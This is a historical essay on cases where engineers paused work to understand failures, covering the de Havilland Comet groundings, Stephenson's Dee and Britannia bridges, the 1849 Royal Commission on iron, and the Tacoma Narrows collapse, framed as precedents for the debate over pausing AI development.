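# When engineers and scientists paused to build understanding before going further: the historical cases

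## What counts as pausing to understand

Engineers and scientists usually improve a technology by building it, watching how it behaves, correcting what fails and building again. Sometimes they stop instead, because nobody can confidently predict how what they have made, or are about to make, will behave. Documented cases range from Britain's iron railway bridges in the 1840s to research in the 2020s on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Most cases come from engineering. Biology belongs among them because its moratoria, especially the 1970s moratorium on joining DNA from different organisms, are the best-known examples of a field stopping itself. People now cite several of these cases as precedents in the debate over whether to pause AI development.

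Some stops have a purpose other than understanding. On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The next day its operator, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), took its Comets out of service. Engineers modified the fleet to guard against every cause they could imagine, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody had found out why the first Comet broke up. On 8 April another Comet crashed near Naples. This time BOAC stopped flying Comets "until more was known", according to the court of inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955). The minister also withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

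When BOAC withdrew its Comets in January, it began stripping down each aircraft, partly to discover the cause of the crash, according to a newsreel script from that week, *Comets grounded for Examination* (1954). But the airline did not need the answer to fly again. In April it did, so only the April stop fully counts as a pause to build understanding.

### The terms

Capability work makes a technology larger, faster, more powerful or more widely used. Building a longer bridge span counts, and so does a second airline's order for an aircraft already in service. Understanding means knowing enough about why a technology works or fails that one can predict its behaviour outside past experience. Builders whose ships all float have reliable know-how, but they understand ships in this sense only if they can tell in advance which larger ship would break.

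A pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to some capability work, with the stated aim of learning something first. Research continues during a pause and often speeds up. The definition uses the stated aim because private motives are hard to recover decades later, while a historian can check what people announced at the time and what they then did.

Every pause has a trigger, the event or argument that caused it, such as a failure or a foreseen hazard. It also has a restart condition, which is what people had to know, build or agree on before work could resume. The Comet could fly again after its January grounding once a list of modifications had been made, but after the April grounding investigators first had to explain the crashes.

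A moratorium is a pause that a whole field or a public authority declares on a specific kind of work. A grounding keeps an aircraft type from flying until investigators find a fault and engineers correct it. By that definition, the January withdrawal was not quite a grounding, although the newsreel's title described it as one.

### Bans, abandoned projects, restrictions and tests

A permanent ban has no restart condition, and a moratorium can become a ban without anyone deciding on one if nobody names the conditions for ending it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, as a dispute over human gene editing shows. In 2019 a group writing in *Nature* called for a global moratorium on clinical uses of germline editing, which changes the DNA that children inherit. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the group wanted a temporary stop with no firm expiry date. Francis Collins, then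 director of the US National Institutes of Health, backed it on behalf of the government. This open-ended stop still counts as a pause because its advocates said what should end it. After a fixed period without any clinical use, a country could approve one if it met certain conditions.

Abandoning a technology is also different from pausing to understand it. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed technologies that people delayed, held back from or gave up in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), and very few of his examples involve a plan to learn something and then resume. Risk and cost ended work on the nuclear-powered aircraft. Soviet officials dropped a national computer network. Mechanised sawmills went unbuilt in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, a mistake they might have corrected by checking the statutes.

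The research group AI Impacts uses a different criterion. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have profited from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This includes many abandoned projects but would exclude BOAC, which had its own aircraft, crews and reputation to lose in another crash. Both collections are about whether people can resist a technology at all. Whether a stop produces knowledge is a narrower question, and stopping out of self-interest can produce as much knowledge as stopping to protect others.

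Under a restriction, use continues within tighter limits, such as lower speeds or lighter loads, instead of stopping completely. A railway or airline can keep earning money while engineers look for the fault, but passengers remain exposed to any danger the engineers do not yet understand.

Routine testing is part of capability work if nobody waits for the result. In the summer of 1953, de Havilland, the Comet's maker, ran repeated pressure tests on a section of cabin to find out how long the structure would last, while Comets continued to carry passengers. If the airline had grounded its Comets until the tests were over, the testing would have been part of a pause.

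### Why working practice runs ahead of theory

People commonly build machines and run them for years without understanding them. When the French engineer Sadi Carnot published his study of heat engines in 1824, steam engines had been pumping out mines for more than a century. Yet he wrote that their theory was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance".

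Trial and error can go a long way without theory because each new design resembles the last. Builders who copy a standing bridge with only small changes rely on the older bridge having already withstood all the forces that matter, so they don't need to know what those forces are. The method fails when a change, very often in size, makes an effect important that was previously too small to notice.

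Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638) opens with visitors to the Venetian arsenal recalling an old workman's explanation of why a big ship needs heavier props at its launch than a small one. He told them that the big ship might otherwise break under its own weight. Sagredo, an educated layman, thinks this must be false, because mechanics rests on geometry and a large triangle has the same properties as a small one. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, replies that the workman is right, and that of two machines with the same material and proportions, the larger is the weaker. The physicist Michael Fowler reproduces the passage in *Galileo on Scaling*.

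Simple arithmetic shows that he was right. If a beam fixed into a wall at one end is doubled in length, width and depth, its volume, and so its weight, rises eightfold. That weight acts twice as far from the wall, so its bending effect there rises sixteenfold. The beam's resistance to bending depends on its width times the square of its depth, which rises only eightfold, so the stress in the material doubles. For beams of one shape and material, the stress from their own weight grows in proportion to their length, so at some length the beam can just hold itself up and every larger copy will break. The shipwrights had no such argument, only a rule that held for the sizes of ship they had launched.

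The same thing has happened to professional engineers with far better mathematics. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents, including a series of famous bridge collapses. They found that some factor had been "of secondary importance" to strength or stability in early bridges of a given form but became decisive as the bridges grew larger, as the forensic engineer Sean Brady recounts in *The 30-year failure cycle*. Wind, for example, has little effect on a short, stiff deck but can destroy a long, light one. The designers had followed the accepted rules. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, quotes the pair's explanation in American Scientist (2004) that over the years the basis of the design methods was forgotten "and so were their limits of validity". Each bridge that stood made matters worse, because it seemed to confirm a method that had not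 yet reached its limit. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), a chapter on the same collapses, adds that brand-new designs often do well because their designers start from fundamentals and take little for granted.

More testing can only partly close the gap, according to the sociologist John Downer (2019) in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*. Testers have to decide which features of the world to reproduce. They can control only a limited number of the endless features that might matter, so every test may leave out something important that nobody thought of. One of Downer's examples is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 whose fuselage failed massively over Hawaii in 1988. Its designers had misjudged how aluminium cracks under a particular mix of manufacturing flaws, rivet pattern and salt air. The safety tests did not expose the mistake because nobody had tested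 that mix. Downer calls such a event an epistemic accident, meaning a failure that follows from a false belief that experts had good grounds to hold.

Some accidents happen when small, familiar faults coincide by a rare chance, and investigating one such accident does little to prevent the next. An epistemic accident is likely to recur, because every machine built on the same false belief shares the flaw. Pausing to investigate it is worthwhile because correcting the belief protects all of those machines. By this reasoning, it makes sense to stop a whole fleet after one unexplained crash, even if the crash might turn out to have been bad luck.

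Downer and the bridge engineers disagree about whether anyone could stop in time. Sibly and Walker held that smaller troubles had given warning before each of the great collapses, but designers ignored them or never heard of them. If so, an alert profession could pause before the disaster. Downer doubts that warnings are so easy to recognize, because complex machines depart from prediction in countless harmless ways and the departure that mattered stands out only afterwards. He also credits the safety of modern airliners to tens of millions of flights in very similar aircraft, with a careful inquiry after each accident. On his argument, a field that stops before it has any such experience can learn only from tests and models, from which it will learn less.

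### Five questions

Asking the same questions of each case makes it easier to compare episodes as different as a bridge collapse and a voluntary halt in genetics. The political scientists George and Bennett describe this procedure in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*: researchers write general questions in advance, ask them of every case, and consider only the aspects of each case that bear on them. This report uses five questions: what triggered the stop, who could enforce it, what people learned, what let work resume, and what people gave up by stopping.

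What triggers a pause affects what follows. After a failure there is wreckage to examine and usually an official inquiry with power to call witnesses, whereas a pause over a foreseen hazard rests on an argument that people can go on disputing. The power to enforce a pause also varies widely. BOAC could ground its own Comets within a day, and the minister could ground every Comet flying under a certificate by withdrawing it. The scientists who wanted a moratorium on germline editing could compel nobody, and asked nations to commit to one voluntarily.

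The main question about learning is how widely the new knowledge applied, since an inquiry may settle why one bridge fell and still leave designers unable to say whether a different one will stand. The main question about resumption is whether the condition people finally accepted was the one they had announced, since work can also restart because money or patience has run out. The losses caused by a pause are the hardest to add up. Idle aircraft and cancelled orders appear in company accounts, but patients harmed by a treatment arriving five years late may never learn that it could have come sooner.

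### What a comparison of cases cannot show

About a dozen episodes over 180 years are too few for statistics, and people tend to see patterns in small collections. Sibly and Walker noticed that the bridge disasters they studied fell roughly thirty years apart, but sensibly offered this only as "a point for discussion".

How the cases are chosen is a deeper problem. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes re-examined three well-known studies that had looked only at cases where the outcome of interest occurred. When she tested their arguments on cases picked without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed each time. Similarly, even if every known pause had a regulator behind it, that would prove little about regulators if the fields that kept building had them too. This section therefore also considers welded ships, early jet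 engines and the Lockheed Electra, a turboprop airliner, where building or flying continued while engineers looked for the cause of failures. These three cases help, but they were also picked for their outcome, so they don't make the sample a fair one.

Some stops left no record. A public disaster leads to an inquiry and hundreds of pages of findings, but a firm that quietly shelves a design because its calculations look doubtful may leave nothing for historians to find. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of them still unexamined. He argues in the Verfassungsblog essay that the true number may be a good deal higher, since unbuilt technologies are barely remembered, if at all. The missing cases probably make it look as though only deaths persuade people to stop. Even in documented cases, motives are uncertain, because people who gave up a project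 for fear of its risks may look, in hindsight, as if they had merely noticed that it would not work.

We cannot observe what would have happened without the pause. If a field halts a line of research and no disaster follows, the halt may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. We cannot tell which from the historical record, and the difficulty is worst for hazards that people foresaw and then avoided. The Comet comes closest to an exception, because we know what happened when the airline resumed flights without an explanation for the earlier crash. Sixteen days after the first Comet returned to passenger service, another crash killed 21 people.

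## Iron railway bridges in Britain, 1845 to 1849

In 1845 the engineer Robert Stephenson had two difficult bridges to design for the Chester and Holyhead Railway, which was to link London with the Irish ferries. For the River Dee, near Chester, he chose a longer version of a type of iron girder he had used for years. For the Menai Strait, between mainland Wales and the island of Anglesey, no existing type would do, so he had nearly two years of experiments done before anyone began making the main spans. The Dee Bridge collapsed in May 1847, seven months after it opened. The Britannia Bridge across the strait, with spans almost five times as long, opened in 1850 and carried trains until a fire in 1970.

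### The Dee girder

A load on a beam squeezes the top and stretches the bottom. Cast iron withstands squeezing well but stretching badly, and large castings nearly always contained hidden flaws, so plain cast-iron girders could cover only modest spans. Around 1839 Stephenson and his colleague George Bidder built a 60-foot span using the trussed girder. They added wrought-iron rods to the cast iron to carry the tension, which wrought iron withstands much better.

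In *Life of Robert Stephenson*, the engineer William Pole describes the version at the Dee. Each girder had a clear span of 98 feet and was made of three castings bolted end to end. A chain of three wrought-iron links ran along each side. The middle link was level with the girder's lower edge, and the outer links sloped up to anchorages about four feet above the girder's top. Workers tightened the chains with screws until the chains pressed upwards on the casting, much as the chains of a suspension bridge hold up a roadway. Stephenson expected properly tightened chains to carry the whole weight of a passing train.

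The chains did not help as he assumed, for two reasons that he later explained himself. First, cast iron is stiff and snaps after bending only a little, whereas the chains had to give a good deal before they pulled hard. The casting could therefore break before the chains carried half their intended load. Second, the chains were anchored to the two ends of the girder, not to the ground as in a suspension bridge, and no strut held the raised anchorages apart. The harder the chains pulled, the more they squeezed the girder's top flange, the ledge of metal along its upper edge, with four feet of leverage.

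According to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*, the designers had made the girder's bottom flange larger than the top one, in the ratio 16 to 3, because cast iron is much stronger in compression than in tension. The safety factor was only 1.5, so by calculation the girder would break at one and a half times its expected load.

Before trains could use the bridge, Charles Pasley, the government's inspector general of railways, had to approve it. He disliked this kind of trussing. The engineer James Sutherland, quoted in American Scientist, wrote that Pasley "virtually admitted" having passed the bridge because so many apparently successful ones already stood. None of those was as long. Sutherland blamed the mistake on "group myopia" among the leading engineers, which seems fair, since Pasley was relying on the same past successes as everyone else.

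William Fairbairn, an ironmaster and shipbuilder, cautioned Stephenson about cast-iron girders a few months before construction, according to the National Transport Trust. After the bridge opened, a painter working on it measured with his ruler that one girder sagged five and a half inches under a train. Petroski (2007) recounts in *Why Things Break* that this girder later broke and had to be replaced. Sibly and Walker would count this as the kind of smaller trouble that comes before a great collapse. But bad castings were common enough that one could have explained a single broken girder, and Stephenson saw nothing wrong when he inspected the bridge a few hours before it fell.

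### Why it fell

On the afternoon of 24 May 1847, workers spread about 18 tons of broken stone over the bridge's timber deck to protect it from sparks, as cinders from an engine had recently burnt down a bridge on another railway. A girder in the last span broke into three pieces under the next train to cross. The engine reached the far side, but the carriages fell into the river and five people died.

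Stephenson told the inquest that the tender, the wagon behind the engine, had left the rails and struck the girder sideways. Two eminent engineers supported him, but eyewitnesses did not, and the government's two investigators also rejected his explanation. They calculated that neither the casting nor the chains were strong enough alone. The bridge was strong enough if each took its share of the load, but they considered this very hard to achieve. They also concluded that heavy, repeated loads gradually weaken cast-iron girders.

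People have kept proposing causes ever since. Pole thought the chains had crushed the top flange, and that the shape of the fractures confirmed this. In Petroski's earlier analysis, which UNC Charlotte follows, the chains pulled off-centre, so the flange buckled sideways and the girder twisted as it failed. The deck would have made this worse because it rested only on the inner side of each girder.

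Peter Lewis, a materials engineer at the Open University, argues instead that the failure began at the bottom edge of the castings, where a decorative moulding had sharp corners that would concentrate stress. He thinks a crack started at a small flaw in a corner and grew a little with each train, a process known as metal fatigue. The National Transport Trust prefers this explanation because twisting does not account for the brittle cracking. Lewis's explanation also fits the testimony of a witness who saw a crack open from the bottom, although he was standing some 700 yards away.

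The cause of the collapse will probably remain uncertain, because parts of the broken girder were lost in the river, but the explanations are compatible. The extra stone explains well why the bridge failed when it did, but a sound bridge would have carried it, so some other weakness must already have removed most of the safety margin. All the later explanations place that weakness in the design or the material, which other bridges shared. At the time, the inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death but likewise concluded that the girder had been too weak for fast trains and that the hundred or so bridges like it were unsafe.

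### Testing the Britannia tubes

At the Menai Strait, Stephenson first proposed cast-iron arches. The Admiralty objected in the spring of 1845, because tall ships would have had full headroom only near the middle of each arch. Suspension bridges swayed too much for trains. So Stephenson turned to an untried idea, a rectangular tube of riveted wrought-iron plates, large enough for trains to run through and stiff enough to act as a beam.

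Nobody had yet built a large wrought-iron beam, so engineers had no rules for designing one. Pasley told Parliament that he approved of the tube but, with no earlier examples to reassure him, wanted suspension chains kept as extra support. Stephenson agreed to keep them for the time being. He then asked Fairbairn to test model tubes, and a few months later brought in the mathematician Eaton Hodgkinson to work out how the results would apply at full size.

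In the first series Fairbairn loaded 9 cylindrical, 5 elliptical and 10 rectangular tubes, between about 17 and 30 feet long. The cylinders lost their shape under heavy loads, which suggested trying rectangular ones. In almost every tube the top failed first. Its thin plates buckled long before the iron itself was crushed, and no existing formula for the strength of beams allowed for this. Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn* follows the work through Fairbairn's letters.

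Fairbairn thickened the top, then looked for a stiffer shape. On 14 October 1845 he tested a rectangular tube whose corrugated top looked like a pair of spectacles in cross-section. The top and bottom were now almost equally strong. The corrugations later became a row of square cells running the length of the tube, which were easier to build and let workers get inside to rivet and paint.

Stephenson's office was probably designing the Dee girders in these same months. If the bridge later collapsed because a girder's top flange buckled, he was already paying for experiments on that kind of failure. He does not seem to have made the connection, perhaps because cast iron is so strong in compression that the top of a cast-iron girder looked like the safe part.

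The experimenters next built a model one-sixth the size of the planned tube, 75 feet long between supports and weighing between five and six tons. From July 1846 they hung weights from its middle until something broke, replaced the damaged part with stronger plates and loaded the model again. The bottom plates tore first, at about 35 tons. With a stronger bottom, the model held 43 tons before the sides gave way. After they stiffened the sides, the next recorded failure was again in the bottom, at 56.3 tons. Fairbairn points out in *An account of the construction of the Britannia and Conway tubular bridges* that by then a quarter of a ton of added iron had raised the model's strength by more than half.

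They rebuilt the model seven times in all. The final version held 86 tons, about two and a half times the first load, and was about equally strong throughout. It needed only one extra ton of iron, but they could not have worked out where to add it with any calculation available in 1845.

Fairbairn applied the results to the real bridge using a formula of Hodgkinson's, which gives the breaking load at the middle of a beam as C × a × d / l, where a is the area of iron in the bottom, d the depth, l the span and C a number found by experiment. For cast iron C was 26, and the 56.3-ton test gave about 73 for the new tube. In a tube six times larger in every dimension, a is 36 times greater while d / l stays the same, so the predicted breaking load was about 2,018 tons.

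The tube's own weight, however, would grow 216-fold, to about 1,100 tons. Galileo's Salviati had explained this effect. The model could carry about eleven times its own weight, but an exact enlargement could carry less than twice its own, so nobody could judge the bridge by how easily the model held itself up.

The experiments also helped to settle the argument over chains. Early in 1846 Hodgkinson still wanted chains and Fairbairn did not, so Stephenson designed the stone towers to work with or without them. He gave up the chains later that year, partly because he had more confidence in the tubes and partly because a suspended platform for erecting the tubes would have been very expensive.

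The pause was only partial. The railway's directors were impatient, and masons laid the first stone in April 1846, before the large model was finished. The company ordered iron plates that July. But workers didn't drive the first rivet in the tubes until August 1847, after Stephenson's staff had completed the first full set of working drawings in March and the model tests had ended in April. A 400-foot tube for the same railway's bridge at Conway then served as a full-scale trial. When workers removed the timbers from under it in January 1848, it sagged by about the calculated amount.

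According to Pole, the experiments cost about £5,300, less than 1 per cent of the little over £600,000 spent on the whole bridge. The delay probably cost more. The preliminary tests took much longer than the directors had expected, and the two tubular bridges held up completion of the line. Part of the delay came from manufacturing the tubes and lifting them into place, which would have been slow in any case.

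### What the Royal Commission tested

The Dee jury had asked for a government inquiry into iron bridges, and in August 1847 the Crown appointed a Royal Commission. Its members included Hodgkinson and Robert Willis, a professor at Cambridge. They were to find principles that would let engineers use iron with confidence under heavy, fast trains. They examined witnesses and ran experiments on the effects of repeated and moving loads, which ordinary strength tests left out.

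In tests of repeated loading, a steam-driven cam pressed down the middle of a cast-iron bar and let it spring back about four times a minute, in some cases 100,000 times in all. The commissioners' report of 1849 expresses each bend as a fraction of the deflection at which a steady load would break the bar. Bars bent to one-third of that deflection were no weaker afterwards, but those bent to one-half broke in fewer than 900 bends. Similarly, every sound bar survived 4,000 blows that bent it to one-third of its breaking deflection, and none survived 4,000 at one-half. In one test, however, a weight equal to half the breaking load, dragged slowly back and forth 96,000 times, left a sound bar apparently unharmed.

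The dividing line was about right. Aitken (1973), in *Cast iron railway bridges*, a British Rail study, gives mid-nineteenth-century cast iron a tensile strength of 7.5 tons per square inch and a fatigue limit of 3.38. The fatigue limit, the stress below which repeated loading does no harm, is thus 45 per cent of the strength, which agrees well with the dividing line, although the figures apply only to small bars and stress is not quite the same measure as deflection.

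The commissioners were much less successful at explaining why the bars broke. They reported "a peculiar crystalline fracture", which reinforced a common belief that repeated use turned fibrous iron into crystals. Petroski notes that this belief lasted for the rest of the century. The commissioners had found a limit that designers could use without understanding how cracks grow, but they had little basis for extending it to other metals or shapes. Dealing with whole structures took much longer fatigue tests, such as those on the Comet a century later.

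Engineers disagreed about whether a moving train strained a bridge more than a standing one. At the Dee, investigators found that the surviving spans sagged less under a moving locomotive than under a standing one. Willis led the commission's work on the question. In the larger trials, at Portsmouth dockyard, a loaded carriage ran down a slope and across two cast-iron bars nine feet long. A load of 1,120 pounds bent the bars by 0.6 inches at rest, 0.8 inches at 10 miles an hour and 1.5 inches at 30. It took 4,150 pounds to break them at rest, but only 1,778 pounds at 30 miles an hour.

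George Gabriel Stokes, a Cambridge mathematician, worked out why. A load crossing a flexible beam travels down into a dip and up again. To turn it upwards the beam must push with more than the load's weight, just as a car presses harder on the road at the bottom of a hollow. Stokes first ignored the beam's own mass. When the effect is small, his solution gives a simple rule for the fraction by which motion increases the sag at the middle:

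increase ≈ 16V²S / (gL²)

Here V is the speed, S the sag under the same load at rest, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the span. For the Portsmouth bars at 30 miles an hour, the rule gives an increase of about 0.6, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate. The measured increase was 1.5. The rule still shows that speed matters a great deal for short, flexible bars. The commission also tested a real bridge at Ewell in Surrey. Its span was 48 feet, and it sagged a fifth of an inch under a standing engine. For this bridge at 50 miles an hour, the rule gives an increase of about 2 per cent.

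The measured increase at Ewell was about one-seventh, well above the prediction but far below the alarming results from Portsmouth. The prediction ignored the bridge's mass and vibration and the jolting of the engine. Stokes then analysed the opposite extreme, a light load on a heavy bridge, where the result depends on how the crossing time compares with the bridge's natural period of vibration. Most railway bridges lay between his two cases.

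### What changed

Railway building continued, including the building of iron bridges. Fairbairn completed two bridges with hollow wrought-iron girders in Lancashire in July 1847, two months after the Dee collapse. The first Conway tube was carrying trains by April 1848, while the commission was still at work. Stephenson later estimated that at least 25,000 railway bridges had gone up in the United Kingdom by 1856.

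The government responded immediately by asking for a restriction. On 23 June 1847 the Railway Commissioners, who oversaw the railway companies, wrote to every company to ask for details of its iron bridges. They hoped that companies would strengthen any doubtful bridges and slow their trains in the meantime. Pole describes this as a request, with no penalty attached. A few days later the Commissioners disclaimed all responsibility for the strength of bridges that their own inspectors had passed.

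Stephenson strengthened his trussed girders by putting sloping struts under those at the Dee and adding cast-iron pieces along the top of others, to fill the gap between the raised anchorages. He used the corrected design again in 1847 for 96-foot spans over the Arno in Italy. Engineers then gave up trussed girders, chiefly because the wrought-iron girders that came out of the Britannia experiments were better. The collapse had discouraged engineers from using the old type, but the change was much easier because a replacement was almost ready.

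The Royal Commission advised that a bridge's greatest load should never exceed one-sixth of the stationary weight that would break it at the middle. On trussed girders it urged only the greatest skill and caution. It did not judge wrought-iron plate girders, because nobody yet knew how they would age. Stephenson had told the commissioners that a collection of facts would be valuable but that binding conclusions would "hamper the profession very much". They agreed that legislation on the form of iron bridges would be a mistake, and no new law followed. The commissioners also complained that engineers' practice varied widely on many important points, and in 1864 Pole thought the complaint was still almost as justified.

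## Tacoma Narrows and the London Millennium Bridge

Suspension bridges, which Robert Stephenson had rejected for the Menai Strait, were vulnerable to wind as well as to trains. Between 1818 and 1889, storms destroyed or badly damaged ten of them in Europe and the United States, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied such failures and added diagonal stay cables to limit any motion caused by wind. Twentieth-century designers thought the stays were unnecessary and left them out, according to *American Scientist*.

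In November 1940, wind brought down a four-month-old bridge at Tacoma, Washington, which had the third-longest suspension span in the world. In June 2000, a new footbridge in London swayed so much under its first crowds that it closed two days after opening. Both designs met the accepted rules of their day, which did not cover the motion that caused the trouble. The Tacoma bridge stayed open to traffic while research was under way, but the London bridge stayed shut until engineers had made the measurements they lacked.

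### A long, narrow, shallow deck

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables and usually gets some stiffness from a truss, an open steel framework along each side. In 1909 the engineer Leon Moisseiff introduced deflection theory, a method of calculation, to American suspension bridges. It showed that the weight of the cables and deck does much to steady a long span under traffic, so the truss could be far lighter. Designers treated wind only as a sideways push and blamed the earlier collapses on traffic and poor workmanship.

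Clark Eldridge, an engineer in the state highway department, first designed the Tacoma bridge with a truss 25 feet deep. The federal Public Works Administration, which was to pay 45 per cent of the cost, made the state hire a more prominent consultant, Moisseiff. He replaced the truss with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep and said his changes would cut the cost from $11 million to $7 million. The state's engineers called his plan "fundamentally unsound", as WSDOT records, but the project went ahead. Traffic forecasts justified only two lanes, so the deck was also very narrow.

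| Bridge | Opened | Main span (ft) | Depth of truss or girder (ft) | Width (ft) | Span ÷ depth | Span ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 90 | 168 | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 74 | 209 | 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 39 | 350 | 72 |

The Golden Gate Bridge's span was 50% longer than Tacoma's, so Tacoma's length was well within engineers' experience, but its slenderness was outside it. The closest comparison was the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which had been moving in the wind since 1939.

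### Research on an open bridge

From the first week of May 1940, as workers finished the steel floor, the deck at Tacoma rose and fell in waves. Some of the men chewed lemons to avoid seasickness. The state's engineers had heard rumours about the Bronx-Whitestone and contacted Moisseiff, who admitted that two of his recent bridges were moving in a similar way, though much less. The engineers fitted hydraulic jacks at the towers as shock absorbers, but the jacks made no noticeable difference.

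The bridge still opened on 1 July. That summer the deck often moved in waves of one to five feet, sometimes in a wind of only 4 miles an hour. Engineers told the newspapers that the bounce was harmless. They had some reason to think so, because the deck moved only up and down and the structure seemed able to withstand the motion. In the autumn it even stayed steady in winds of more than 50 miles an hour.

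The State Toll Bridge Authority, which owned the bridge, also hired F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to test models in a wind tunnel. WSDOT's history gives two dates for his contract, May and September, and two costs, $14,500 and $20,000. Even the higher figure is about 0.3 per cent of the $6.4 million spent on the bridge. Farquharson and his students built a 54-foot model of the whole bridge and an 8-foot model of a length of deck. Under certain conditions the model began to twist. According to WSDOT, Farquharson later told reporters that if the real bridge ever did that, "it would be the end of the bridge".

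Federal defence research had priority over his work, so he did not finish until 2 November. He blamed the solid girders and suggested either cutting holes in them or covering them with curved steel plates that would deflect the wind. On 6 November he and Eldridge agreed to start with plates on the south side. They expected to install enough plates within ten days to steady the bridge considerably in a south wind, and to cover both sides in 45 days.

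The next morning a south-westerly wind reached 42 miles an hour. The deck moved in its usual waves until shortly after ten o'clock, when it suddenly began to twist. Within minutes it was tilting up to 45 degrees each way, completing a cycle every five seconds. Police closed the bridge, and everyone on it got off. At 11:02 a 600-foot length of roadway fell, and by 11:10 the rest of the main span had fallen too. The only death was that of a dog in an abandoned car.

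Closing the bridge in the autumn of 1940 would have kept people off it but would not have saved it, because wind moves a deck whether or not there is traffic on it. Reports of movement in the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge had reached Tacoma in the summer of 1939, and workers did not hang the first section of deck until March 1940. A few months of model tests before then might have exposed the fault while the deck was still only a design.

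### Why the deck twisted

Physics textbooks long gave the collapse as an example of resonance, in which a small push repeated at a structure's natural frequency builds up a large motion, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. Wind flowing past a blunt object does push rhythmically. Swirls of air called vortices break away from its upper and lower edges in turn, at a frequency of roughly

f ≈ S × U / D

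where U is the wind speed, D the depth of the object and S the Strouhal number, which depends on its shape. For a deck like Tacoma's, S is about 0.11. A wind of 42 miles an hour is about 62 feet a second and the girders were 8 feet deep, so the vortices should have broken away about 0.85 times a second. The deck was twisting 0.2 times a second, less than a quarter as fast. The two frequencies would have matched in a wind of about 10 miles an hour. Vortices may well explain the waves of the summer, which came in light winds and could be absent in strong ones, but their rhythm does not explain the twisting.

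Flutter explains the twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. When the deck tilts slightly, the wind separates from the edge of the windward girder and curls into a vortex against one face of the deck, where the low pressure twists the deck further. The steel springs back and overshoots, tilting the deck the other way, so a vortex forms against the opposite face and the twisting force reverses. Because the deck's own movement sets the timing of the vortices, their force stays in step with the twisting even in a steady wind. During each cycle, the moving air adds energy and friction within the structure, known as damping, removes some. Below a critical wind speed, damping removes more energy than the air adds and the twisting dies away, but above that speed each twist is larger than the one before.

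A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare reduces this to one equation for the angle of twist θ, with each prime mark denoting a rate of change:

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here b is the structure's damping, ω its natural frequency and a the wind's contribution, which depends on wind speed. The deck swings at close to its natural frequency, and the size of the swing is proportional to e^((a − b)t/2). The motion fades if a is smaller than b and grows exponentially if a is larger. Other effects slow the growth at large angles, but at Tacoma they did not stop it before the deck broke.

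The distinction matters to a designer because resonance is worst at one wind speed and weakens above it, whereas flutter remains a danger at higher speeds. The critical speed for flutter must therefore be above any wind the bridge will meet. Physics Today cites a 2003 article by Bernard Feldman, who found no sign of a resonance peak in the twisting as wind speed changed. The article also reports the view of Billah and Scanlan, in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991), that the wind amplified the twisting directly. Their paper did much to turn physicists against the resonance explanation.

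The deck had withstood stronger winds before, so flutter alone does not explain why it began to twist that morning. The twisting probably started because a steel band slipped. The band fastened the north cable to the middle of the deck, and when it slipped, it left the cable in two unequal parts, which made twisting much easier. Engineers still disagree about parts of this sequence, but the main mechanism is well established, so WSDOT seems to overstate the uncertainty when it calls the exact cause a mystery.

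### The inquiry and the second bridge

The Federal Works Agency appointed three engineers, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, to investigate. They delivered *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941) less than five months after the collapse. They found that the bridge could safely resist the static forces "usually considered in the design of similar structures" (reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). They blamed its excessive flexibility and noted that the deck had behaved like an aerofoil. They attributed the motion to random turbulence in the wind, an explanation that flutter has since replaced. They also wrote that engineers understood very little about how wind acts on a moving deck and should test models of new suspension bridges in wind tunnels, advice that did not depend on the turbulence explanation.

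One of the three, Othmar Ammann, had designed the Bronx-Whitestone with Moisseiff as his consultant, so he was judging a practice he had shared, though few people had a stronger reason to want the right answer. That same March, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a review of more than a century of wind damage to suspension bridges. He concluded that the motions at Tacoma were not new and "had simply been forgotten". Sibly and Walker later found the same loss of knowledge behind other bridge collapses.

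Engineers around the world re-examined suspension bridges already in use and took steps to limit their movement, according to Invention & Technology. Even before the collapse, in the late 1930s, engineers had added cables to several slender bridges that moved unexpectedly, but they could not agree whether to run the cables from the tops of the towers down to the deck or from the bottoms of the towers up to the main cables. The Bronx-Whitestone stayed open, and nobody declared a moratorium on long suspension bridges, though designers stopped making them ever lighter and shallower. From 1942 to 1954 a federal advisory board coordinated research on their stability in wind. Archives West's *United States Public Roads Administration Advisory Board* lists Farquharson and all three members of the 1941 inquiry as board members.

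The replacement at Tacoma opened in October 1950. It reused the old piers but had a deep, open truss in place of the solid girders. Gratings along the roadway let air pass through the deck, and hydraulic dampers absorbed movement. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* points out that the design otherwise resembled Eldridge's original plan. The following winter the bridge withstood sustained winds of up to 75 miles an hour without twisting or bouncing.

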